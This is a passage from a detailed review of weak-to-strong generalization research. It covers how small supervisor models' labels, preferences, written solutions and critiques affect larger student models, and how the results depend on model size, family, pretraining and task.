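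Mallen and Belrose provide a more direct test with the same two models. They study how to spend a fixed labeling budget at notional prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak one. Their basic method trains the student on weak labels first and then on correct ones. One variation adds the log-confidence loss to the weak-label stage. Another includes two weakly labeled examples in every prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the best mix of labels at each budget, averaged over three datasets.

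| Budget | Basic method | With log-confidence loss | With two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60 | 59 | 63 |
| $65 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| $257 | 77 | 76 | 77 |
| $1,025 | 82 | 82 | 84 |
| $4,097 | 87 | 86 | 88 |

The log-confidence loss again brought no gain, but it didn't clearly do harm either. The same one-point difference appears at the largest budget, where the loss has no effect because the best mix contains no weak labels.

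At $65, the two prompt examples raised accuracy from 70% to 75%. The best mix for both methods at that budget was about 650 weak labels and no correct ones, so the extra accuracy must have come from the student making better use of what it already knew and the labels it had. Ordinary training had therefore not elicited everything at that budget. The advantage disappeared at $257, so the suggestion that ordinary training elicits everything may still hold when labels are more plentiful.

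Experiments with similar models also show that the choice of method can matter a lot at this size. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) used Qwen2.5-0.5B to supervise Qwen2.5-7B and tested the student on text that differed from its training data, a different problem from the one EleutherAI studied. Across eight methods, some of which combined three supervisors, PGR ranged from −0.43 to 0.86. The gap between supervisor and ceiling was only 4.4 percentage points, which exaggerates the spread, but the best method still recovered 3.8 of those points, while most of the others recovered less than 1.5.

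The failed additions are also not fully independent of each other. Most of them push the student towards its own prior, so they could all fail for the same reason. And because the log-confidence loss was the default, relabeling and filtering had to improve on a student that already used one of the additions.

EleutherAI cautioned that its negative results may not carry over to larger models, because the log-confidence loss helped OpenAI's largest students so much. Naive fine-tuning had clearly left much of those students' knowledge unelicited. Eliciting knowledge from larger models can also be easier. When Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned models on MMLU questions, 256 or 1,024 correct examples didn't reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew.

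The team concluded from this inconsistency that people supervising a superhuman model would need a source of correct answers more reliable than their own unaided judgment. For example, the log-confidence loss lowered the student's score on five of the 21 datasets, and the team could tell which five only because it had the answer keys.

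## How the result depends on the models chosen

EleutherAI's findings come from a single pair of models. Llama 3 8B is larger than Qwen1.5 0.5B, is more accurate after fine-tuning, and comes from a different developer with different pretraining. Any of these differences could affect how much a student gains from weak labels, and one pair can't show which do.

### Four meanings of "weak" and "strong"

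Models can differ in size, ability, family and pretraining. Size is the number of parameters, and ability is a model's score on the task. Only ability enters the PGR formula. Models in the same family share much of their data and training. Pretraining covers how much text a model has learned from, and which text.

Model size, family, amount of pretraining, and ability usually change together, but some designs separate them. Pythia models of different sizes learned from the same text, so comparing them varies size within one family. Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining, varies the amount of pretraining while size and family stay fixed. To test whether a shared family matters, researchers can draw supervisors and students from the same few families and try every pairing. Ability is the hardest to isolate because it tends to rise with both size and pretraining.

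### Overlapping errors

Two models with similar accuracy can fail on different questions, which affects what one can learn from the other. Suppose a supervisor answers 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the student answers 60 correctly before it trains on weak labels. The table shows two ways their errors could overlap.

| Number of questions | Similar errors | Unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
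| Both right | 55 | 45 |
| Only the supervisor right | 20 | 30 |
| Only the student right | 5 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 10 |

A measure called error consistency compares the models' agreement with what chance would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, which is 0.75 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. Expected agreement is the share for two models with the same accuracies but independent errors, which is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55 in both cases. Error consistency is therefore 0.44 in the first case and 0 in the second.

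A student that copied every label would score 75, whether its errors were similar to the supervisor's or unrelated to them. Suppose the student follows 90% of the labels that correct its mistakes and 40% of the labels that contradict its right answers. With similar errors it ends up with 55 + 18 + 3 = 76 right answers, and with unrelated errors 45 + 27 + 9 = 81. The terms in each sum are the answers both models had right, the mistakes that labels corrected, and the right answers the student kept despite wrong labels. If the ceiling is 85, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.1 with similar errors and 0.6 with unrelated ones, although the starting accuracies are the same. Unrelated errors help only because this student follows correct labels more often than wrong ones. If it followed both equally often, the overlap in errors would make no difference.

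In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether real models follow this pattern. They paired four supervisors of roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-2) with three students of 7 to 9 billion (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). They trained all 12 pairs on 15 of OpenAI's language datasets, for a total of 180 weak-to-strong runs. They used EleutherAI's code, with LoRA and the log-confidence loss.

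Their similarity measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), extends error consistency to probabilities. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average of these sums over all questions replaces observed agreement in the error consistency formula. Two models that give "yes" probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 count as nearly alike, although rounding would give them opposite answers. On these yes-or-no tasks, CAPA added little to plain error consistency.

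Goel and colleagues measured the similarity between the fine-tuned supervisor and the student before the student was trained on weak labels, when it had only a classification head added. They also measured how much accuracy the student gained over that starting point, which differs from PGR. Similarity and gain had a correlation of −0.85, so students tended to gain more when the two models' errors differed more.

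Much of that correlation comes from accuracy. A student that starts near chance agrees little with any competent supervisor and has the most to gain. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation shrank to −0.35. The shared variation (the square of the correlation) fell from 72% to 12%.

Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between model pairs on the same task. It therefore helps explain why some tasks produce larger gains than others, but it is weak guidance for choosing a supervisor. The evidence is also weaker than 180 independent runs would provide. If the 12 pairs behave almost alike on each task, the runs are closer to 15 independent observations, and a correlation of −0.35 among 15 observations could easily be chance.

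Goel and colleagues also excluded three other supervisors, including Qwen2.5 0.5B, because some of their students lost accuracy. These supervisors were less accurate than the students were before training. The result therefore applies to supervisors that initially outperform their students. The remaining supervisors did so on average, scoring 79.2% against the students' initial 75.1%. After training on weak labels, students averaged 82.5%, compared with a ceiling of 86.3%, which gives a PGR of 0.46.

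To find out where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling had answered correctly. The student was right on 71.9% of the questions that only the ceiling got right, which fits OpenAI's original explanation that weak labels bring out an ability the strong model already had. The student was right on 42.2% of the questions that only the supervisor got right. They attribute this to complementary knowledge, meaning things the supervisor passed on that the strong model had not learned from correct labels. The student was right on about 12% of the questions that both got wrong.

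The 42.2% probably overstates how much knowledge the supervisor passed on. Retraining a model on a different random half of the data changed about 11% of its answers. These changes probably fall on borderline questions, which should be more common where the supervisor and ceiling disagree. Still, 42.2% is far enough above 12% that some transfer seems likely.

If different errors do help the student, that benefit may shrink as models become more accurate. Goel and colleagues compared the errors of 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, matching models of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after correcting for chance agreement. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions.

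Shared errors also affect models that grade other models. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models that resembled them, after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). These results are all correlations. To show that similarity causes the effects, researchers would have to make a model's errors less similar to another model's without changing its ability, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

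### Size and ability

Combining several small models is one way to raise a supervisor's ability without using a larger model. *EnsemW2S* trains up to five copies of a small model, one after another, on the same labeled data. The training of each new copy focuses on the parts of answers that earlier copies got wrong, and a weighted combination of all the copies produces the weak labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5 3B supervising Qwen2.5 7B on science questions (ARC), questions about cause and effect (QuaRTz) and mathematics (Math-MC).

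| Model | ARC | QuaRTz | Math-MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single supervisor | 54.0 | 81.3 | 61.7 |
| Combined supervisors | 57.0 | 85.2 | 64.0 |
| Student of the single supervisor | 56.7 | 85.0 | 62.9 |
| Student of the combined supervisors | 58.7 | 88.1 | 65.0 |
| Strong ceiling | 59.4 | 88.8 | 65.9 |

Combining supervisors improved both the labels and the students, but the students' lead over their own supervisors shrank on all three datasets, for example from 3.7 to 2.9 points on QuaRTz. The students did better because their labels were better, and there is no sign here that they generalized further beyond them. The weighting also mattered, since a combined supervisor made of five copies with equal votes scored 76.0% on QuaRTz, worse than a single copy. The students in this table also trained on the supervisors' correctly labeled data, so their scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

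*EnsemW2S* also used OpenAI's public code to test GPT-2 models and Qwen-1.8B on SciQ. In one version, the supervisors learned from easy questions and labeled hard ones for the students. Combining copies of the smallest GPT-2 made the supervisor more accurate, but students the size of GPT-2-xl or larger did not improve. Apparently, a supervisor can become more accurate and still be too weak for its labels to help a much stronger student.

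The same experiment included two students of similar size but very different ability. Qwen-1.8B scored far higher than GPT-2-xl when both were trained on correct labels, but it recovered less of its performance gap under weak supervision. The paper concludes that ability describes the difference between weak and strong models better than size does. The comparison shows that size is a poor guide, but it can't isolate the effect of ability because the two models also come from different developers and were trained on different text.

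The paper's Pythia results better isolate the effect of model size. QuaRTz questions have two options, so guessing gets half of them right. The supervisor with 70 million parameters scored about 50%, and its students stayed between 50% and 51% at every size from 160 million to 2.8 billion. Over the same range, the ceiling rose from 51% to 73%. Using a larger student didn't help when the supervisor's labels contained almost no information.

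With a 1-billion-parameter supervisor and single-supervisor labels, the student's size made some difference. The supervisor scored 62%, the 1.4-billion-parameter student 58.9%, and the 2.8-billion-parameter student 61.5%, so neither student beat the supervisor. When the supervisor trained on easy questions and all three models were tested on hard ones, the supervisor scored only about 54%, and the same two students beat it with 56.8% and 58.1%. Whether a student beats its supervisor can therefore depend on how the experimenter divides the questions, even when the models stay the same.

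### Pretraining

A strong student could outperform its supervisor because of its size or because of what it learned in pretraining. Two theory papers from 2026 study the pretraining explanation, using models simple enough to prove results about.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a model to a single direction in d-dimensional space. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and its correct label depends only on its position along one true direction. The student has to find that direction to learn the task. The weak supervisor is a fixed direction that partly matches the true one.

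The inputs vary most along one direction, which the student can estimate from unlabeled data during pretraining. The proof assumes that this direction is close to the true one, so that the student starts close enough to the true direction for training to bring it closer despite the supervisor's bias. It also assumes that this bias is limited, that the training steps are small, and that the inputs vary enough along the direction of greatest variation for the student to detect it.

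Without the head start, a student that begins in a random direction fails to learn even from correct labels. Yao and colleagues adapt this result from earlier work, and it depends on two conditions. The task must give no simple linear or quadratic clue to the true direction, and the number of examples must grow only in proportion to d. With the head start, the student's expected squared distance from the true direction after T steps is at most

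(1 − r)^T × D₀ + [1 − (1 − r)^T] × D∞

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. D₀ is the squared distance at the edge of the region, and r is a small rate of progress per step. D∞ is the level at which the bound flattens out, which rises with the step size and the supervisor's bias. The formula describes a student that improves at first and then stalls because its labels are flawed.

The bound guarantees that a student inside the region is closer to the true direction than its supervisor only if the supervisor is outside the region. If the supervisor is also inside, the paper's inequality implies that the supervisor's distance from the true direction is at most φ/μ, where φ is the supervisor's bias and μ is the strength of the pull towards the true direction. The supervisor's squared distance is then at most φ²/μ², while D∞ is at least 2φ²/μ², so the bound doesn't guarantee that the student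 does better.

Weak-to-strong generalization does not always require a pretrained student. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyzes it in a small network that starts from random weights. Yao and colleagues acknowledge such results and limit their claim to language models, where they consider pretraining central.

Their experiments support that narrower claim. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with supervisors of about 1 billion parameters from the same families. The task was to judge which responses were more helpful or less harmful. Early checkpoints, such as the first 15 from Pythia, did not outperform their supervisors. Performance rose across later checkpoints and then leveled off. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often early in training, so the first 15 cover only about 3% of the training run.

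This is a controlled comparison, because the student's size, design and family stay the same. Ability still rises with pretraining, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The team also trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen model, so the experiment tests a restricted kind of student. On the harmlessness data, the accuracy of linear probes explained about 90% of the variation in the Pythia students' scores. The probe and the student are both linear classifiers on the same frozen model, which makes this result less surprising.

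In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) ask how training on weak labels could bring out knowledge a student already has. In their model, a reward is the sum of several tasks, each of which depends on one direction. Pretraining has taught the student which small subspace contains each direction, but not the direction itself. The supervisor is a small network that has almost found the direction for one task.

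The student can provably find this direction from a number of examples that grows roughly as s^1.5, where s is the dimension of the subspace. This number doesn't depend on the full dimension of the input, which may be far larger. The student also keeps what it has learned about the other tasks if those tasks occupy more of its neurons than the target task or carry less weight in the reward. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels can overwrite what the student has learned about related tasks.

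The theorem's definition of success differs from PGR. Its guarantee on the target task is limited by the supervisor's errors. Awano and Suzuki consider the student better than the supervisor because it learns the target task and retains other tasks that the supervisor never learned. A student could meet this standard with a PGR of zero.

The weak-to-strong student also differs from the ordinarily fine-tuned student in its inputs, not only its labels. It trains on a transformed version of the supervisor's output and on inputs it generates itself, which lie almost entirely in the relevant subspace, while the fine-tuned student gets inputs from the whole space. Much of the weak-to-strong student's advantage therefore comes from better-chosen inputs, which OpenAI's design doesn't provide. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and a symmetric relation between input and reward, and covers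 only the first layer of a two-layer network.

Awano and Suzuki checked the theory on synthetic data with 1,024 dimensions, a 128-dimensional subspace and two tasks. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, suitably initialized neurons for the target task had an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction, where 1 is perfect. Neurons for the other task kept an alignment near 1.0 with their own direction. After 20 million steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the target neurons had still not converged, and neurons for the other task had drifted towards the target direction. Neither theory paper compares model families.

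### Model family

If models from one family make the same mistakes, a supervisor's mistakes should be harder for a student from the same family to correct. The best evidence that models in a family share mistakes comes from *CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026). It collected wrong answers to mathematics problems from small and large Qwen and Llama models and used GPT-4o-mini to sort the errors into types. It then ranked the types by frequency and compared the rankings.

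For Qwen, the combined ranking from three small models had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from the 72-billion-parameter model, where 1 means an identical order. For Llama, the correlation was 0.88. Across families, it fell to 0.46 between small Llama models and the large Qwen model, and 0.43 between small Qwen models and the large Llama model. These correlations describe kinds of error, while CAPA compares answers to the same questions, so two models could make arithmetic errors equally often but never on the same problem.

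Wu and colleagues also put critiques of the small models' mistakes into the large models' prompts. This raised the average score of Qwen2.5 72B on three mathematics tests from 68.8% with ordinary worked examples to 70.3% with critiques of Llama errors and 71.6% with critiques of Qwen errors. Llama 3.1 70B also gained more from critiques of its own family's errors, and for both models, critiques of the other family's errors brought about half as much improvement. The large models never trained on weak labels, so this is not a test of weak-to-strong training. Shared errors could even have opposite effects in the two settings, because a model that tends to make a certain mistake benefits more from a warning about it but is also more likely to learn it from wrong labels.

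Goel and colleagues provide the best controlled comparison of model families for weak-to-strong training itself. Three of their supervisors come from the same families as their three students. The table shows the percentage of questions each student answered correctly, among those its supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right.

| Supervisor | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
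| Gemma 2 2B | 71.0 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 69.4 | 73.3 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.0 | 77.2 | 73.4 |

The same-family pairs, on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, average 72.6%, and the cross-family pairs average 72.8%. Each model appears in one same-family pair and two cross-family pairs, so a generally better student or supervisor can't produce a difference between these averages. On questions that only the supervisor got right, the averages are also close, at 41.3% within families and 40.7% across them. These rates don't show how many such questions each pair had, and pairs with more similar errors would have fewer. But similarity varied little between pairs on the same task, so the question counts probably didn't differ much. With only three same-family pairs, the comparison could miss a small effect.

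Most other claims about the effect of model family rest on a single pair of models. EleutherAI's experiment with a Qwen supervisor and a Llama student shows that supervision across families can work. It doesn't show whether this works better or worse than supervision within a family, because there was no Llama supervisor of similar ability for the same student. The contrast between GPT-2-xl and Qwen-1.8B doesn't isolate the effect of family either, and neither does the failed transfer of a method from small Qwen models to Claude Sonnet 4, in which family, size and training all changed.

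## How the result depends on the task and the kind of supervision

In most of the experiments so far, the weak supervisor answered yes-or-no questions. People who oversee language models also choose the better of two responses, write examples of good work, and comment on drafts. Researchers have tried small models in each of these roles. Some students learned almost nothing and others apparently exceeded their ceilings, but the studies measured success in very different ways.

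### Class labels on unfamiliar data

In the original experiments, the supervisor trained on the same kind of data that it later labeled. A human overseer may have to judge a different kind, as when a radiologist reads scans from an unfamiliar machine. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* simulated this problem with supervisors that learned from one source of data and labeled another. In a first test, the supervisor learned from ordinary photographs and labeled images with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor.

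The main image tests used wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from new hospitals, and satellite images from a different period. AlexNet supervised a much newer vision model. Average accuracy was 45.6% for the supervisor, 46.8% for the student and 81.2% for the ceiling. Average PGR was about 0.02, compared with about 0.61 for the same models on ImageNet without a distribution shift. The high ceiling shows that the student could learn the tasks, but training on the weak labels didn't elicit this ability.

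The result was milder for text. When Qwen2.5-0.5B supervised Qwen2.5-7B on product reviews, PGR fell from 0.53 without a shift to 0.30 with one. The student's lead over its supervisor still grew, from 0.9 to about 1.4 percentage points, and PGR fell only because the gap between supervisor and ceiling grew faster, from 1.7 to 4.4 points. The student in the shifted test also had more training examples, which may have offset some of the harm from the shift.

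The paper's remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one. The student first trains only on examples where all supervisors agree, because otherwise it could give the most weight to the supervisor closest to its predictions before training. It then trains on all the data while adjusting the weights. It usually gave the most weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data, although it was trained without correct labels. With three supervisors, RAVEN raised average PGR on the shifted images to 0.16, from 0.10 with a simple average of their labels, but most of the gap remained.

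A supervisor can also fail by relying on a clue that merely tends to accompany the right answer, such as grass in pictures of cows. Researchers call this a spurious correlation. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proves theorems that split each model's error into one part from noisy labels and another from spurious correlations. The second part arises when groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, make up different shares of the training and test data. A student picks up less of the supervisor's reliance on such clues when the two models represent those clues differently. This may explain Goel and colleagues' finding that students gain more from supervisors whose errors differ from their own.

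### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Accuracy isn't the only property an overseer might want to pass on. Research on other properties is at an early stage, and Ye, Xiao and Hui titled their 2024 work on safety, toxicity and legal reasoning a pilot study. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested four properties, with Pythia models of 14 million and 410 million parameters as supervisor and student:

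- **Fairness:** predictions of high income from census data should be equally common for men and women.
- **Robustness to style:** the model should still recognize the sentiment of a sentence after a rewrite in, for example, Shakespearean language.
- **Adversarial robustness:** small changes designed to fool the model should not change its answer.
- **Privacy:** an attacker should not be able to extract text from the emails the model trained on.

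The team counted a property as generalizing if the student did better than its supervisor but worse than the ceiling. They tested this with no special training for the property, with such training for the supervisor only, and with it for both models.

| Models trained for the property | Fairness | Style | Adversarial | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
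| Supervisor and student | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle row is the best test of whether a property can pass through labels. Only robustness to style met the criterion there, with 72% accuracy for the supervisor and 75% for the student. But a property marked "no" can still transfer in part. Special training raised the supervisor's adversarial accuracy from 71% to 78%, and the student also improved but stayed below the supervisor. Students of fairer supervisors also became fairer. In the last row, the student was trained directly for the property, so its gains can't all come from the weak labels.

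The privacy result is a weak test of generalization. The supervisor's privacy training protects the emails it saw, but the student trains on a different set. When only the supervisor had privacy training, the attack recovered 14% of the supervisor's text and 44% of the student's. Larger models also memorize more, so the ceiling leaked more than the supervisor and there was no gap for the student to recover.

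The adversarial result also depended on the models. With a 70-million-parameter supervisor, the student no longer became more robust to adversarial attacks, even when both models were trained for robustness.

### Preferences

Students in OpenAI's reward-modeling experiments recovered only about a tenth of the gap, even though choosing the better of two responses is easier than writing a good one. *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2025) reached a much more favorable conclusion: feedback from a 125-million-parameter model can match or exceed human feedback.

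Tao and Li used about 100,000 pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's public preference data, in which crowd workers had marked the more helpful and harmless response. They trained OPT-125M on half of the pairs and used it to label the better response in the other half. They then trained larger models on these labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. For comparison, they trained the same models on the crowd workers' labels for the same pairs. They scored each trained model's outputs with a reward model built on Mistral-7B.

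OPT-1.3B scored 4.84 with weak feedback and 4.63 with human feedback, and OPT-13B scored 6.91 and 6.69. Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma students also scored higher with weak feedback. However, the evidence that weak feedback matches human feedback is stronger than the evidence that it exceeds it. Over five other random splits of the data, OPT-1.3B averaged 4.81 with weak feedback and 4.67 with human feedback, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The standard error of that difference is about 0.23, which is larger than the difference. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, students with weak feedback won about half the time.

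OPT-125M agreed with the crowd workers on only 60.6% of pairs, so if the crowd workers were right, about two in five weak labels were wrong. Tao and Li ran experiments that can show whether the reward score detects such errors at all. They trained OPT-1.3B on subsets of the weak labels, and on human labels with the same share flipped at random.

| Training pairs | Reward with OPT-125M's labels | Reward with random flips |
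|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only pairs that match the human label | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only pairs that contradict it | 4.01 | 1.53 |

Removing random errors raised the score by 0.66, so the score is sensitive to them. Removing OPT-125M's disagreements with people didn't raise it. A model trained only on those disagreements scored much higher than the untrained student, which scored about 2.2.

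Tao and Li attribute this to the kind of pairs on which the small model and the crowd workers disagree. When the model and the workers agreed, the reward model scored the chosen response an average of 2.27 points higher than the rejected one. When they disagreed, it scored the small model's choice an average of only 0.36 points lower than the workers' choice, and scored it higher in 44.3% of cases. On their account, the responses in most disputed pairs are similar in quality, and the human labels are often wrong too.

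The same numbers would appear if the reward model and OPT-125M shared a bias. Both learned from preference data, and both might prefer a fluent answer over an accurate one. Experts would need to judge the disputed pairs to settle this. Without those judgments, the measure can detect a supervisor that reverses clear preferences, but not one that makes subtle mistakes the reward model also misses. Subtle mistakes are the greater concern when the supervised model is more capable than its supervisor.

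The result may also not hold for other models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* used DPO on the harmlessness part of the same dataset, with Qwen2.5-0.5B supervising Qwen2.5-7B. With GPT-4o as judge, the student's win rate was higher with human preferences (67.0%) than with weak ones (61.5%), and the PGR was 0.23. Supervisors trained only on helpfulness produced a similar PGR of 0.22, although their students had three times as much training data.

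### Written answers that carry mistakes

A student can learn more from a written answer than from a label, including the answer's style, reasoning and factual errors. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, separated what the supervisor was meant to teach from what it got wrong. They told small models such as Falcon-7B and Llama-2-7B to answer questions in the voice of a pirate. Then they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini on the answers, and had GPT-4o grade style and content separately, each on a scale of 1 to 10.

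When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in a good pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. Students trained on such answers learned the style, but their content scores fell well below those of the original strong model, and fell further with worse supervisors. After training, GPT-3.5-Turbo could no longer handle a request for words that rhyme with "instruct", which it had answered easily before.

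Somerstep and colleagues argue that this trade-off is built into naive fine-tuning. In their mathematical model, the supervisor is biased towards wrong answers, and the original strong model is biased because it hasn't learned the desired behavior. Training pulls the student towards the supervisor, while a regularization strength η pulls it back towards the original model. The student's expected error is then at least

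(1/(1 + η))² × (supervisor's bias)² + (η/(1 + η))² × (original model's bias)²

plus a term that is never negative. With η near 0, the student inherits the supervisor's bias. With a very large η, it stays as it was. No value in between removes both errors.

The proof covers linear regression with one systematically biased supervisor. If the supervisor's errors are random instead, they average out with enough data, and training on the weak labels is merely inefficient. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) also lists several theoretical models with other assumptions, in which training on weak labels is enough for weak-to-strong generalization.

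Somerstep and colleagues propose refining the supervisor's answers before training on them. They put several of these answers in the strong model's prompt as examples, and the strong model then answers the remaining training questions itself. It picks up the style from the examples but uses its own knowledge of the facts. Fine-tuning on the refined answers mostly preserved content scores.

They also compared refinement with OpenAI's improvements, using GPT-4o-mini as the student and Llama-2-7B as the supervisor. On TruthfulQA questions, refinement scored 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style, while bootstrapping through GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 3.8 and 8.4. The confidence loss was not available for OpenAI's closed models, so they approximated it by adding the strong model's own answers to the training data. This approximation scored 7.9 for content but only 2.4 for style, so the student kept its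 knowledge but learned little from its supervisor.

The negative result depends partly on the baseline. Burns and colleagues asked whether the student beat its supervisor, while Somerstep and colleagues asked whether it beat the strong model without any weak supervision. If the supervisor scores 40%, the untuned strong model 60%, the student 55% and the ceiling 70%, then PGR is 0.5. The student meets the first standard but fails the second, because training lowered the strong model's score from 60% to 55%. The second standard is harder to meet with GPT-3.5-Turbo than with a base model, because GPT-3.5-Turbo can already follow instructions and answer questions.

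### Written solutions in mathematics

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better outcome. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised the base version of Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat supervised DeepSeek 67B. The supervisors wrote step-by-step solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K and harder competition problems from MATH.

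In the first stage of the method, the supervisor solves each problem ten times, and the student trains only on problems where the supervisor's most common answer is frequent enough. This improves the labels but makes the questions easier and less varied. With the strictest filter, average difficulty on a five-level scale fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. In the second stage, the student solves the discarded problems. Its consistent answers are added to the training set, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on the result.

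| Models and test | Accuracy, naive | Accuracy, both stages | PGR, naive | PGR, first stage | PGR, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 75.2% | 81.5% | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 27.2% | 35.2% | 0.36 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 62.4% | 72.9% | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 16.8% | 21.8% | 0.66 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

Better labels account for most of the improvement, and restoring the harder questions adds a little more. PGR values above 1 are weak evidence that the students outperformed models trained on correct solutions. On GSM8K, the Llama student answered 15 more of the 1,319 questions correctly than its ceiling did, a lead of about one standard error of either score. On MATH, it answered ten more of 500 correctly. When Shi and colleagues tested the best DeepSeek student on 5,000 MATH problems, its PGR fell from 1.27 to 1.07.

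Someone also has to choose the filter's thresholds, and the table shows results for the best-scoring ones. For DeepSeek on the 500 MATH problems, PGR after both stages ranged from 0.73 to 1.27 depending on the thresholds. An overseer without correct answers wouldn't know which thresholds to use, and the paper leaves automatic selection to future work. Even the lowest PGR is above the naive result, so the method probably helps, but less reliably than its headline figures imply.

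This study and the pirate experiment had more similar results than their conclusions suggest. Naive fine-tuning did poorly in both, especially for Llama 3 on GSM8K. Somerstep and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on weak solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, which often made it worse. In both studies, the strong model improved once it wrote some of its own training data.

The written steps matter too. When Shi and colleagues left only final answers in the GSM8K training data, the student scored 13.6%, below its supervisor's 14.6%. They argue that the steps let the strong model learn how to break down a problem even when the final answer is wrong.

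*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* supports that explanation. Its supervisors were small Qwen2.5 models that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and its students were larger Qwen2.5 models without that training. The ceiling was the same student's performance after its own reinforcement learning. The scores below are for 500 MATH problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor and Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the student.

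| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 59.0% |
| Student before training | 60.2% |
| Student, only solutions with wrong answers | 70.2% |
| Student, all solutions | 71.2% |
| Student, only solutions with correct answers | 79.0% |
| Student after reinforcement learning (ceiling) | 80.2% |

The paper's main result is that weak supervision recovers about 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning. The student in that result was given only solutions with correct answers, which have to be selected using an answer key. Without the key, the student recovered 58% of the gains, which is the relevant figure for oversight.

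The student that saw only wrong answers still gained ten points. It can't have learned the right answers from its supervisor, so it probably learned to work through problems at length. The supervisor's size mattered less than whether it had this habit. A 32-billion-parameter supervisor without reasoning training produced a student that scored 67.2%, four points below the student of the small reasoning model. A base model without this habit can improve a lot by training on flawed solutions. GPT-3.5-Turbo could already write out its reasoning, so such training could help it less and harm it more.

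### Critiques

A weak supervisor can also let the strong model write the answer and only suggest revisions. Suppose a model solves x² = 9 and gives only x = 3. A critic can point to the mistake without solving the equation by asking whether negative numbers could also work. The critic only needs to notice that something may be missing, and the strong model can then find x = −3.

Bad critiques may also do less harm than bad labels. Training pushes a student towards a wrong label, but a model that reads a wrong critique can check it and keep its original answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) make the first part of this argument, provided that the critique does not mislead. They first tested it without training, by having a weak model criticize a strong model's answer and the strong model revise it.

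Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, critiqued answers from the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Phi-4's single-attempt score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, its score rose from 50.5% to 52.0%, a gain of about three questions out of 198. Qwen3-1.7B raised Qwen3-8B's score on 60 competition mathematics problems from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

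The gains look larger when each question gets 16 attempts and counts as solved if any attempt is right. On GPQA Diamond, critiques raised this score from 83.8% to 90.4%. But random guessing on four-option questions would score 99% by the same measure, so a higher score may only reflect more varied answers.

Each revised answer takes two attempts by the strong model, so a fairer comparison sets eight revised answers against 16 plain ones. Critiques still give higher scores on GPQA Diamond (86.4% vs. 83.8%) and IFEval (88.1% vs. 77.8%), but a lower score in mathematics (85.0% vs. 86.7%).

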